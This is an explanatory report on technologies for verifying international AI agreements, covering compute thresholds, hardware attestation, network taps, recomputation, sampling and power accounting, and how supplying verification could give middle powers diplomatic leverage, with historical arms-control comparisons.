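# AI verification technology as a source of international leverage

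## What does it mean to verify AI, and how could it give a state leverage?

AI verification means checking whether a company or government is keeping to an agreed rule about artificial intelligence, without relying on its word. The rule may concern the chips it owns, the data centres it runs or the models it builds. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) similarly defines verification as the process that confirms whether actors comply with agreed rules or obligations. Interest has grown because governments and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on the most powerful systems, and neither has much reason to accept a limit that a rival can secretly ignore. The tools are at an early stage, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that only a small group of engineers is working on them.

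Some people argue that a state investing early in verification technology will gain diplomatic influence and a new industry, because other countries will need what it has built and learned. Tom Milton, who runs a company in Britain that builds such tools, makes this case for Britain in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia as a provider.

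The idea appeals most to middle powers, meaning states with substantial technical or diplomatic capacity that do not lead in frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that such states cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology, which leaves them looking for a narrower source of influence.

### A declared training run

Training is the computing work that makes or changes an AI model. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both use compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

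Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (the number is only for illustration). The size of a run is roughly

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 290 days and 30,000 chips in about 96 days. State A therefore cannot tell from the size of a building whether State B should have declared the run to it. It also has to know how long the chips ran and what they were computing.

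Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call a limit of this kind a compute threshold, and note that an agreement can set it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. The two states presumably worry about dangerous AI, not compute itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use thresholds as a proxy because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule.

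When State A checks State B's declarations, B is the prover and A is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both prover and verifier. The verifier can also be an outside body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for civil nuclear material, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons directly.

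State B now declares one run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. State A has to confirm that the declared run took place as described, and that it met the agreement's other conditions, such as a ban on certain training data. It also has to check that the same data centre did not carry out another large run that B left undeclared, and that B has no undeclared data centre. A prover who means to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so State A gains little assurance from strength in the other three.

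Ruling out an undeclared data centre requires knowing where the world's chips are, and that knowledge is patchy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific facilities. Epoch was looking for large sites and worked from public sources, so a government with an intelligence service should do better. Still, at the speeds assumed above, an undeclared run would need only 10,000 chips, about one in every two thousand, for under ten months.

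### Attestation and hardware-enabled mechanisms

An inspector in the same room as a data centre's computers can learn essentially nothing about their computations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the equipment.

One form of such evidence is compute attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about a chip's identity, its software or the work it has done. Baker and colleagues describe two features it depends on. The first is a secret digital key, held on the chip, that the owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving traces. The second is secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software can record the chip's work and sign the record with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which chip the record came from and that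 nobody has altered it since. In the example, each of State B's chips would produce signed records, and State A would compare their total with B's declaration.

A valid signature shows where a record came from, but the record's accuracy depends on the chip and its software working as their makers claim. State A therefore has to trust the chip vendor instead of State B, which may be no improvement if the vendor is one of B's own companies. A cryptographic proof of the computation avoids this problem because it rests on mathematical assumptions and anyone can check it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking such a proof takes little computation. Generating the proof is the bottleneck, and that burden falls on the prover.

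Attestation is one type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into AI hardware, or attached to it, that reports on the hardware's use or restricts it. An attached mechanism need not involve the chip at all. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier captures all data traffic entering and leaving a data centre and stores a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of it. If the verifier later asks, the prover must show that its declared work corresponds to those fingerprints. Mechanisms that restrict use might, for example, stop a chip from working without a current licence. They are more contentious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier researchers who called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

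### Evaluation and enforcement are separate tasks

People often confuse verification with evaluation, which tests what a model can do or is inclined to do. Suppose States A and B add a clause requiring each to test its declared models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators have to design a good test, while verification has to establish that State B ran the agreed test on the model it actually trained and reported the true result. Either can fail without the other. For example, a government might have a perfect set of tests but no way to run them without exposing secrets, or it might not know that a second model exists.

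Researchers have made some progress on running tests without exposing secrets. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code, then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks this approach is good enough for commercial models, but probably not for secrets that a great power would try hard to steal.

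Enforcement begins after a verifier finds a violation. The IAEA verifies and refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the United Nations Security Council. State A might respond to an undeclared run with sanctions or export controls, or by dropping its own commitments. A few devices both verify and enforce, such as a chip that ensures compliance by being unable to run unapproved work. Otherwise, the distinction matters for any argument about influence, because a state can be excellent at detecting violations but unable to punish them.

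### The UN Scientific Advisory Board's definition

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, published *Verification of Frontier AI* in June 2025. The brief defines verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it extends this to claims about how developers build and use their systems: the properties of a training run, the safety tests and safeguards applied, the results of evaluations, the uses of a model at inference time, and the amount of compute involved. It adds that verification must not compromise the system's security or its owner's proprietary information.

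This is broader than checking compliance with a treaty. It includes a company's claim about its own safety testing, even if no government has made a rule. The Board also uses "attest" in the ordinary sense of vouching for something, so an attestation can come from a human auditor or a whistleblower as well as from a chip's signed record.

Researchers cannot yet reliably verify the inner workings of AI models, and the Board names compute as one of the most promising things to check instead. Frontier AI requires compute, large data centres are hard to hide, and suppliers can withhold chips, unlike an algorithm that has already spread. Compute is also measurable, and few companies make or own much of it; the Board put the share of the most advanced AI chips made by Taiwan's TSMC at about 90 per cent. However, sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and install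 widely, so the Board expects a gradual approach to begin with other techniques, such as cryptographic audit trails or self-reporting by developers.

One system the Board describes closely resembles the agreement between A and B. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the compute would confirm that notification before granting access, and at first the requirement would apply only to large training runs. The Board judged this technically feasible but did not consider the politics. It was much less sure about hardware-enabled checks between rival states. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". Those estimates are now more than a year old, but their wide range suggests that little had been built when the experts gave them.

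### Four routes to leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another state's choices by offering or withholding something it cannot easily get elsewhere. Usefulness alone does not give a state leverage. If Britain, for example, published an excellent verification program that anyone could download, other states might be grateful and think better of British engineers, but Britain would have nothing to withhold. Income alone does not give a state leverage either, since a company can earn money in a competitive market without giving its government leverage over the customers. Verification could produce leverage in this sense by at least four routes.

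A state could gain leverage by supplying verification tools that other states need. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this general approach, advising middle powers to concentrate their resources on becoming indispensable in one segment of the AI supply chain. The model is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Verification devices may be easier to make. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that equipment placed outside the AI chip does not necessarily need the most advanced manufacturing, which makes it easier for a new supplier to enter the market but also for others to copy its product. The supplier gains leverage only if other states need the tools, trust them, and cannot soon make or buy an equivalent.

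Chips offer a more direct source of leverage. A state that controls their supply could sell only to buyers who accept verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the American bans on sales to whole countries, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board raises the possibility of reserving large-scale compute for certified developers in participating countries. Governments already see the supply chain as a source of leverage. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates and several other members of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. It warns of theft or transfer that would give hostile actors "undue economic leverage over the participants", as The National reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Making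 sales conditional on verification gives the supplier leverage only if it controls chips that the buyer cannot replace, can detect misuse, and is willing both to cut off a violator and to keep supplying a buyer who complies.

A state could also act as a trusted third party. If neither A nor B will let the other's inspectors near its models, a third state might certify their declarations or host what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The parties would build and secure it together, so that sensitive tests could run there without either side seeing the other's data. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more generally that when great powers cannot credibly verify one another, technologically capable middle powers can use their institutional credibility to mediate and certify. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware-enabled checks particularly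 attractive where no third party has everyone's trust, and good enough hardware might leave the intermediary with little to do. The third party has leverage only if both rivals trust it and neither can get the same assurance from hardware, its own intelligence services or another intermediary.

The last route to leverage is technical expertise in negotiations. Negotiators have to decide whether the threshold between A and B should count total operations or speed, how much measurement error to tolerate, and what the verifier may ask for after a suspicious reading. A government whose own engineers have built and attacked these systems can tell which proposals would leave a gap and which would expose its secrets unnecessarily. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to develop domestic expertise and their own sets of tests, and to keep parts of those tests secret so that developers cannot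 prepare for them. This expertise gives a state leverage only if it has a place in the negotiations and the other parties want its knowledge or agreement enough to change their terms.

The routes differ in how much cooperation they need from the great powers. A chip supplier can impose checks on a buyer without a treaty, and a toolmaker may find commercial customers, such as companies that want proof of which model is answering them. An intermediary between A and B, or a well-informed delegation, has to wait until A and B want an agreement. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the engineering, but they concede that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build and install verification mechanisms.

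## What can be checked in an AI data centre, and how reliably?

A state can gain leverage from verification only if the checks work, and engineers have built few of them at any scale. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and worked out how each verification method might run in practice and how a cheat might get round it. Their detailed plan, which RAND released as a working paper before formal peer review, has six layers. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate equipment, with devices that copy network traffic in one and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power in the other. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

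Each layer should in principle be enough on its own for every verification task, from confirming a declared training run to ruling out a hidden data centre. A state would use several because any one of them might fail. If State A had two layers that each caught a violation by State B 70 per cent of the time, and the two failed independently, it would have a 91 per cent chance of catching the violation (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The gain depends heavily on that independence. If both layers used chips from the same factory, a single flaw could defeat both.

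### Signed workload certificates

A workload certificate is a compute attestation about a workload, which is any job that a computer runs, such as training a model or answering a user's question. When State B trains a model, its chips could sign a certificate that links the finished model to the code and data that produced it. Later certificates could link particular answers to that model. State A would then have a chain of signed records from the training data to the model's use, and could check the signatures without entering the building.

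Some of these checks already work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that existing attestation can show an outsider that a processor or network chip is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, can also show which code is running. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, which should keep even the machine's owner from reading the data inside, and then signs the result. State A could, for instance, supply secret safety tests and State B its model, both encrypted. The two states would first inspect the program that runs the tests, which would release only a pass or a fail. According to Baker and colleagues, companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature.

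With certificates, State B could prove that a specific model came from specific code and data, or that it passed a specific test. The equipment is the AI chip, which needs secure boot, a protected key and software that can identify the work the chip is doing. State A learns very little beyond the result. As with any attestation, State A has to trust the chip's maker, and it also has to believe that State B has not tampered with the chip since it was made.

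Valid signatures do not show that State B has handed over every certificate, because it could delete the ones that reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. A chip could keep a running count of its certificates in storage that the owner cannot alter, so that a missing one would leave a gap. It could instead run at reduced capacity until the verifier confirms receipt of its latest certificates. Alternatively, each certificate could include the amount of computing it covers, so that State A could compare the total with what State B's chips were able to do. A harder problem is that State B might encode a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, as ordinary-looking data. Nobody has a complete method for recognising weights hidden this way.

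Researchers have broken the security features of current chips many times. Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current or next-generation AI chips would hold up against a determined state. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Certificates might eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because they come from the place where the computing happens. But a state that needed to verify an agreement soon would have to use other methods.

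### Network taps and recomputation

A large training run spreads across thousands of chips, which exchange data as they work. A network tap is a device that copies some or all of this traffic as it passes along a cable. Because the tap is separate from the AI chips, State A can trust it without trusting the company that made State B's chips. Naci Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can also retrofit taps to existing data centres, either inside them or on their connections to the outside world.

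Tapping the links between servers is more practical than tapping the links between AI chips, but it covers less. Links between chips carry about a terabyte per second, often through proprietary connections, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and follow more open standards, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside each server. Even at the lower speed, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds, so the system has to keep either a random sample of the traffic or a short fingerprint of it.

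The fingerprinting scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* divides the light in the data centre's optical fibres with a passive splitter, which contains no processor that either side could secretly reprogram. Fingerprints of the data would not expose signals that State B might hide in the timing of messages or in their technical labels, so a separate gateway device removes those signals. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months and would spend comparatively little on parts.

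Copied traffic does not by itself show what the chips computed, but State A can check this by recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the recorded work to see whether it matches the declaration. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. State B would declare these checkpoints along with its training code and data. State A would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and compare the result with the later one. To check inference, State A would re-run a sample of user requests and compare the answers with those recorded.

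State B will not hand its model to State A for this purpose, so the work has to happen somewhere that both can secure, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. State A would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. State B would control the room around them, limiting what information could leave, accompanying the operators, and making sure that nobody took out a storage device. The whole model could enter the room while only a small result came out, much as an information barrier hides the details of a warhead from an inspector.

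An honest recomputation can still fail to match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total, so the result depends partly on the hardware and on chance. State A has to allow enough tolerance for honest work to pass, but too much may let State B cheat within the margin. Baker and colleagues believe that developers can remove most of this variation from inference at low cost. For training, they cite experiments from 2023 in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

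Even after a successful match, State B might have fabricated the record of a training run that never took place. It could, for example, join segments from several different runs. Each segment would reproduce correctly, and the only errors would be at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss. State A could respond by applying a test that takes little compute to every segment. It could also require State B to train on the data in a random order that State B did not choose, or check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it had supposedly just processed. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and no theory guarantees that they would catch a new method of forgery. Random ordering also fails when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

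Taps and recomputation together can prove that a sample of declared work happened as described. Showing from the traffic that a data centre ran *only* the declared work is much harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. The equipment consists of the taps, storage for the records and the trusted cluster. The taps copy all of a data centre's traffic, which would also make them a good tool for espionage, so both states have to trust them. Baker and colleagues propose that the states agree on one simple, open design, watch its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take apart a random few. They concede that this would be challenging.

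### Checking a random sample

Recomputing everything would roughly double the cost of AI, but State A needs to repeat only a small part of the work, as long as State B cannot predict which part. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases its design on this idea. State B first commits to its records, for instance by lodging digital fingerprints of them, so that it cannot change them later without detection. State A then chooses at random which records State B must reveal.

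Suppose that State B has committed to 100,000 records and that 1 per cent of them are false. A record chosen at random has a 0.99 chance of being true. The chance that two in a row are true is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that all of 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. State A will therefore find at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. In general,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n,

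where f is the share of records that are false and n is the number checked. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. With ten million records, 300 checks would still give State A about the same 95 per cent chance.

Smaller violations take more checks to detect. If only 0.1 per cent of the records were false, State A would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. But an agreement like the one between A and B is meant to prevent very large violations. Suppose that State B's records cover 3 × 10^26 operations, each record covers the same amount of computing, and State B has passed off a prohibited run of 10^26 operations as something else. A third of its records would be false, and ten checks would expose the violation about 98 per cent of the time.

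These figures assume that every check gives the right result. If recomputation detected a false record only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks, with 1 per cent of records false, would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest records could also fail, which would cause diplomatic trouble. If one in a thousand did so because of rounding differences, State A would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each batch of 300. The two states would have to agree in advance on what happens after a failed check, presumably starting with a second test of the same record.

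Repeated checks make hidden training more likely to be detected. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, simulated a device that slipped a hidden training step into batches of apparently ordinary inference. Checking one batch had about a 46 per cent chance of exposing it, and checking ten raised the chance to above 99.7 per cent. Because the activity was simulated, this confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real equipment.

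A more basic limitation is that sampling can find false records only among the records that exist. If State B runs a prohibited job and never logs it, every record in the log may be true. If so, f is zero, and State A has no chance of finding a false record whether it checks 300 records or all 100,000. State A needs other evidence of how much computing took place to tell whether the log is complete.

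### Power and memory measurements

The usual proposal for testing completeness is compute accounting. State A estimates how much work State B's chips could have done in a given period, subtracts the work it has verified, and asks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, a declared data centre with 60,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier, running at 40 per cent of full speed, can perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 180 days. State B's declared run used 2 × 10^26, which leaves 1.7 × 10^26. That is more than enough for an undeclared run above the threshold, so State B has to show that the chips were idle or doing permitted work the rest of the time.

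Power sensors can help to establish whether a chip is idle or busy, because an idle chip draws much less electricity. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, secured computers would compare the readings with what the declared work should have required. State A would look for chips that used more power than their declared work needed, declared jobs that took suspiciously long, and detailed patterns of power, heat or electromagnetic emissions that did not match that work. The sensors can be fairly simple and need not interfere with the chips, and engineers can add them to existing data centres.

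These measurements can support the claim that no large job is missing from the log. They provide little information about what a job was, and they reveal less than a network tap would, although a detailed power trace could still reveal something about how a company trains its models. State A has to trust the sensors, the seals that protect them, and its own model of how much power a job should use. Both states would want to inspect the sensors for the same reasons they would want to inspect the taps.

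Precision is the main difficulty. In the example, a 10 per cent error in estimating the total would be 0.37 × 10^26 operations, well below the threshold of 10^26. In a data centre ten times the size, the same percentage would be 3.7 × 10^26, and State B could fit three prohibited runs inside the margin of error. Random errors on individual chips would largely cancel out across a large site, but a consistent bias would not. Baker and colleagues expect external measurements to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much. Such amounts will matter more as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute. Better precision might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

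State B could also exaggerate how much computing its declared jobs needed, for instance by claiming to have run the same job twice, and use the excess to hide undeclared work. State A would have to look for duplicated jobs and for calculations that serve no purpose, which are harder to detect. Power readings are therefore useful only in combination with recomputation, since State A must know that the declared work is genuine before subtracting it from the total.

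State A could also check what the chips hold in memory. It could send a group of chips a large amount of random data, ideally enough to fill their memory, and require them to return it. If they can return all of it, they have little room left to store a hidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, discusses another option, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory to be compared with the declared job. The snapshots would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so the comparison would have to take place inside the secure processor or a trusted cluster. State A would be relying on the processor to be secure and the memory measurements to be accurate.

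Restricting what chips can do may be easier than measuring what they do. Chips training a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are a small amount of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could answer users' questions efficiently but could not combine for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables, but would not need to see the code. The limit would be less suitable for services that send or receive video, because video needs far more capacity than text.

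### Inspections, interviews and intelligence

Physical inspection is the simplest way to check chips that a state has declared. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this immediately, and they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The equipment is ordinary, although it should show signs of any tampering. Inspectors would learn the size and layout of a site but little about its models. State A would not have to trust State B's chips, but it would have to trust its own inspectors and cameras and depend on State B to let the inspectors in.

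Inspecting a declared site gives no information about a building that State B has not declared. Every method described so far has the same limitation, since nobody can tap the cables or measure the power of a data centre they do not suspect exists. Satellite images, infrared cameras and suppliers' records could provide leads to undeclared sites, but State B might put its computers underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. It could also divide a training run between many small sites. Scher and Thiergart note that several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to do this even if it was inefficient.

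They therefore recommend tracking the chips instead. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record each chip when it is made and then confirm its location at intervals, by inspection or location verification, until it is destroyed. Baker and colleagues would check only a random sample and might exempt owners of small quantities. The same sampling formula applies, with the same limitation. A sample drawn from a register can reveal registered chips that have gone missing, but not chips that were never registered, most obviously the millions already in use.

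Advocates of an agreement tend to present this gap as manageable. According to Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Even if that is right, the remaining one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 200,000 chips, or twenty times the number that State B needs for a prohibited run in under ten months. It would be difficult for State B to gather enough of them under one control without anyone noticing. But the 99 per cent estimate also covers compute that states could declare, so a verifier could not infer from it that they had done so.

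Staff may notice violations that instruments miss, and large AI projects have involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those totals exclude most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A whistleblower programme could give staff regular private meetings with the verifier, show them some of their employer's declarations, and reward them for reporting a false one. In interviews, inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for inconsistencies.

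Staff could provide evidence on any claim in the agreement, including one about a secret site, and interviewing them requires hardly any equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to agreed topics to protect unrelated secrets. State A has to trust that at least some staff will tell the truth or lie in ways it can detect. It is hard to know how much confidence to place in this, because a government could confine a violation to a small, carefully vetted group and keep them under surveillance. AI systems that take over more of the engineering will also reduce the number of people who need to know.

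National intelligence services can look for violations without the other state's permission. They can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computer networks, and they may find a data centre that no inspector would have known to visit. But intelligence is difficult to share. A state that is certain of a violation might be unable to convince other members of the agreement without exposing its source, and a state with a weak intelligence service would have to rely on a state with a stronger one. Spying also tends to reveal far more than the agreement requires, which gives the other side a reason to resist.

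The methods may strengthen one another, because evading one often requires help from more people, which gives another method more chances to detect the evasion. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides its computers under water to avoid satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build such a facility, and an employee could reveal the project. Similarly, a state that wanted to sabotage the security features of its chips would need help from engineers at the designer or the factory.

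### How close are the methods to being usable?

Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could have verified each of six kinds of agreement in 2025, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
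| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because the sender has to accept some risk that the receiver will misuse what it gets. The row on data centres matters most for leverage over frontier AI, since it covers agreements like the one between A and B. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with such agreements by installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and building a mutually verified data centre for the sensitive analysis. This essentially combines the external monitoring and trusted cluster described above.

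They reached this answer under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. They supposed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also supposed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too. Their optimism about the engineering still depends on a "serious effort", and five years of ordinary academic research would probably not qualify.

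Baker and colleagues are more cautious and give no date. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but expect both chip-based and external methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Only the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The vast majority of the approaches they examined would need years of research before use.

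The three reports agree on the broad picture, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's report and Harack's, and Aaron Scher co-wrote Harack's and the report with Thiergart. The field is small enough that the same people often review one another's work. None of the reports includes a test of a complete system, so their timetables are expert judgements about engineering that nobody has attempted.

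Funding gives some indication of the effort so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure add-on devices, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. By comparison, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost several billion dollars. Baker and colleagues also judged that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. On this evidence, the five years of serious effort had not begun when Harack and colleagues published their estimate.

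### What have engineers built?

Work has since moved from papers to hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo Design, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers despite small random differences between runs. Amodo's other work includes network traffic fingerprints, power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory is empty. Such a system might show that a data centre is serving a specific approved model, but it is harder to check that a long training run followed its declared code.

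The other main project comes from Lucid Computing, a start-up that tests verification equipment in working data centres. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out the company's 18-month plan to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will carry the institute's normal work during the tests. Lucid wants to verify where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it, and which model is loaded.

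The design combines several of the methods above. A separate security chip starts before the rest of the server, checks the other components and signs the power readings. Confidential computing provides evidence of which software and model are loaded. A network device limits and measures traffic without keeping a copy of its contents. Another computer inside the data centre then compares this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt. To cheat, an operator would have to make several kinds of evidence agree, although the evidence about the loaded model still depends on the security of the chips.

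The project's most useful feature may be that Lucid builds and repairs the system while the institute runs the red team, a group of specialists who try to defeat it as a real cheat would. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The red team will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and physically tamper with the equipment. Both sides agree beforehand on how to publish the results, including failures. A company that wants to sell verification equipment has an interest in showing that it works, so this arrangement should make a good result more believable.

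Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of the H100 benchmarks, the same margin as in the compute-accounting example. The system should also detect unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above an agreed level, and Lucid aims to repair every serious software vulnerability that the red team finds. Meeting the power target on 16 chips would be encouraging, but checking a large data centre might require a much smaller error.

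Neither company's account includes test results. Amodo describes its pilot as work in progress, and Lucid's is only starting. Lucid also offers outside researchers free use of a facility in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish their findings. The site had one equipment cabinet when Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* advertised it. The cabinet was suitable for testing power, network and physical checks, but AI chips were not guaranteed.

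Amodo has also graded progress on the engineering needed for recomputation, according to a summary by Lucid Computing. It found that the algorithms had advanced considerably, but that the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the means of proving that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits were all behind schedule. Attack testing had not started. Amodo would benefit from more investment in this technology, so it has some reason to emphasise unfinished work, but its grades are consistent with the lack of published results.

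Lucid acknowledges that its system will not be good enough to verify a treaty and cannot detect computing on undeclared or unmonitored equipment. No one yet knows how to expand the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The number of devices would grow with the size of the data centre, and a verifier would need assurance that workers had installed every one correctly.

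## When does the ability to verify make an agreement possible, and who gains?

Even if engineers solved the problem of scale, States A and B might refuse to install the equipment, because an inspection that shows State A that B is keeping the agreement may also show A where B is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

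Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both be better off if they could negotiate the same outcome without arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals arm anyway, is incomplete. A state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the inspections would cost very little compared with an arms race. Something else must make states unwilling to allow such inspections.

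### Transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, State B can invest in weapons and State A can respond with a costly action, such as sanctions, counter-arming or war. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is a minimum chance of detection, high enough that B would lose by cheating. This minimum is higher if B could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. The security requirement is a limit on openness, beyond which A would learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it knew. No agreement is possible if the transparency requirement takes more openness than the security requirement allows.

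States can avoid this conflict when they can detect cheating without the other side's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because battleships under construction were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They reached no such agreement on air and land forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. It worried especially that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would stop believing in that guarantee.

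The conflict was more severe in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even with no weapons programmes to hide, while American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that safe inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. This is a strong claim because the war had several causes, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to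 the regime.

The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because their launchers were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed to monitor a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor was only part of the solution. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect important secrets.

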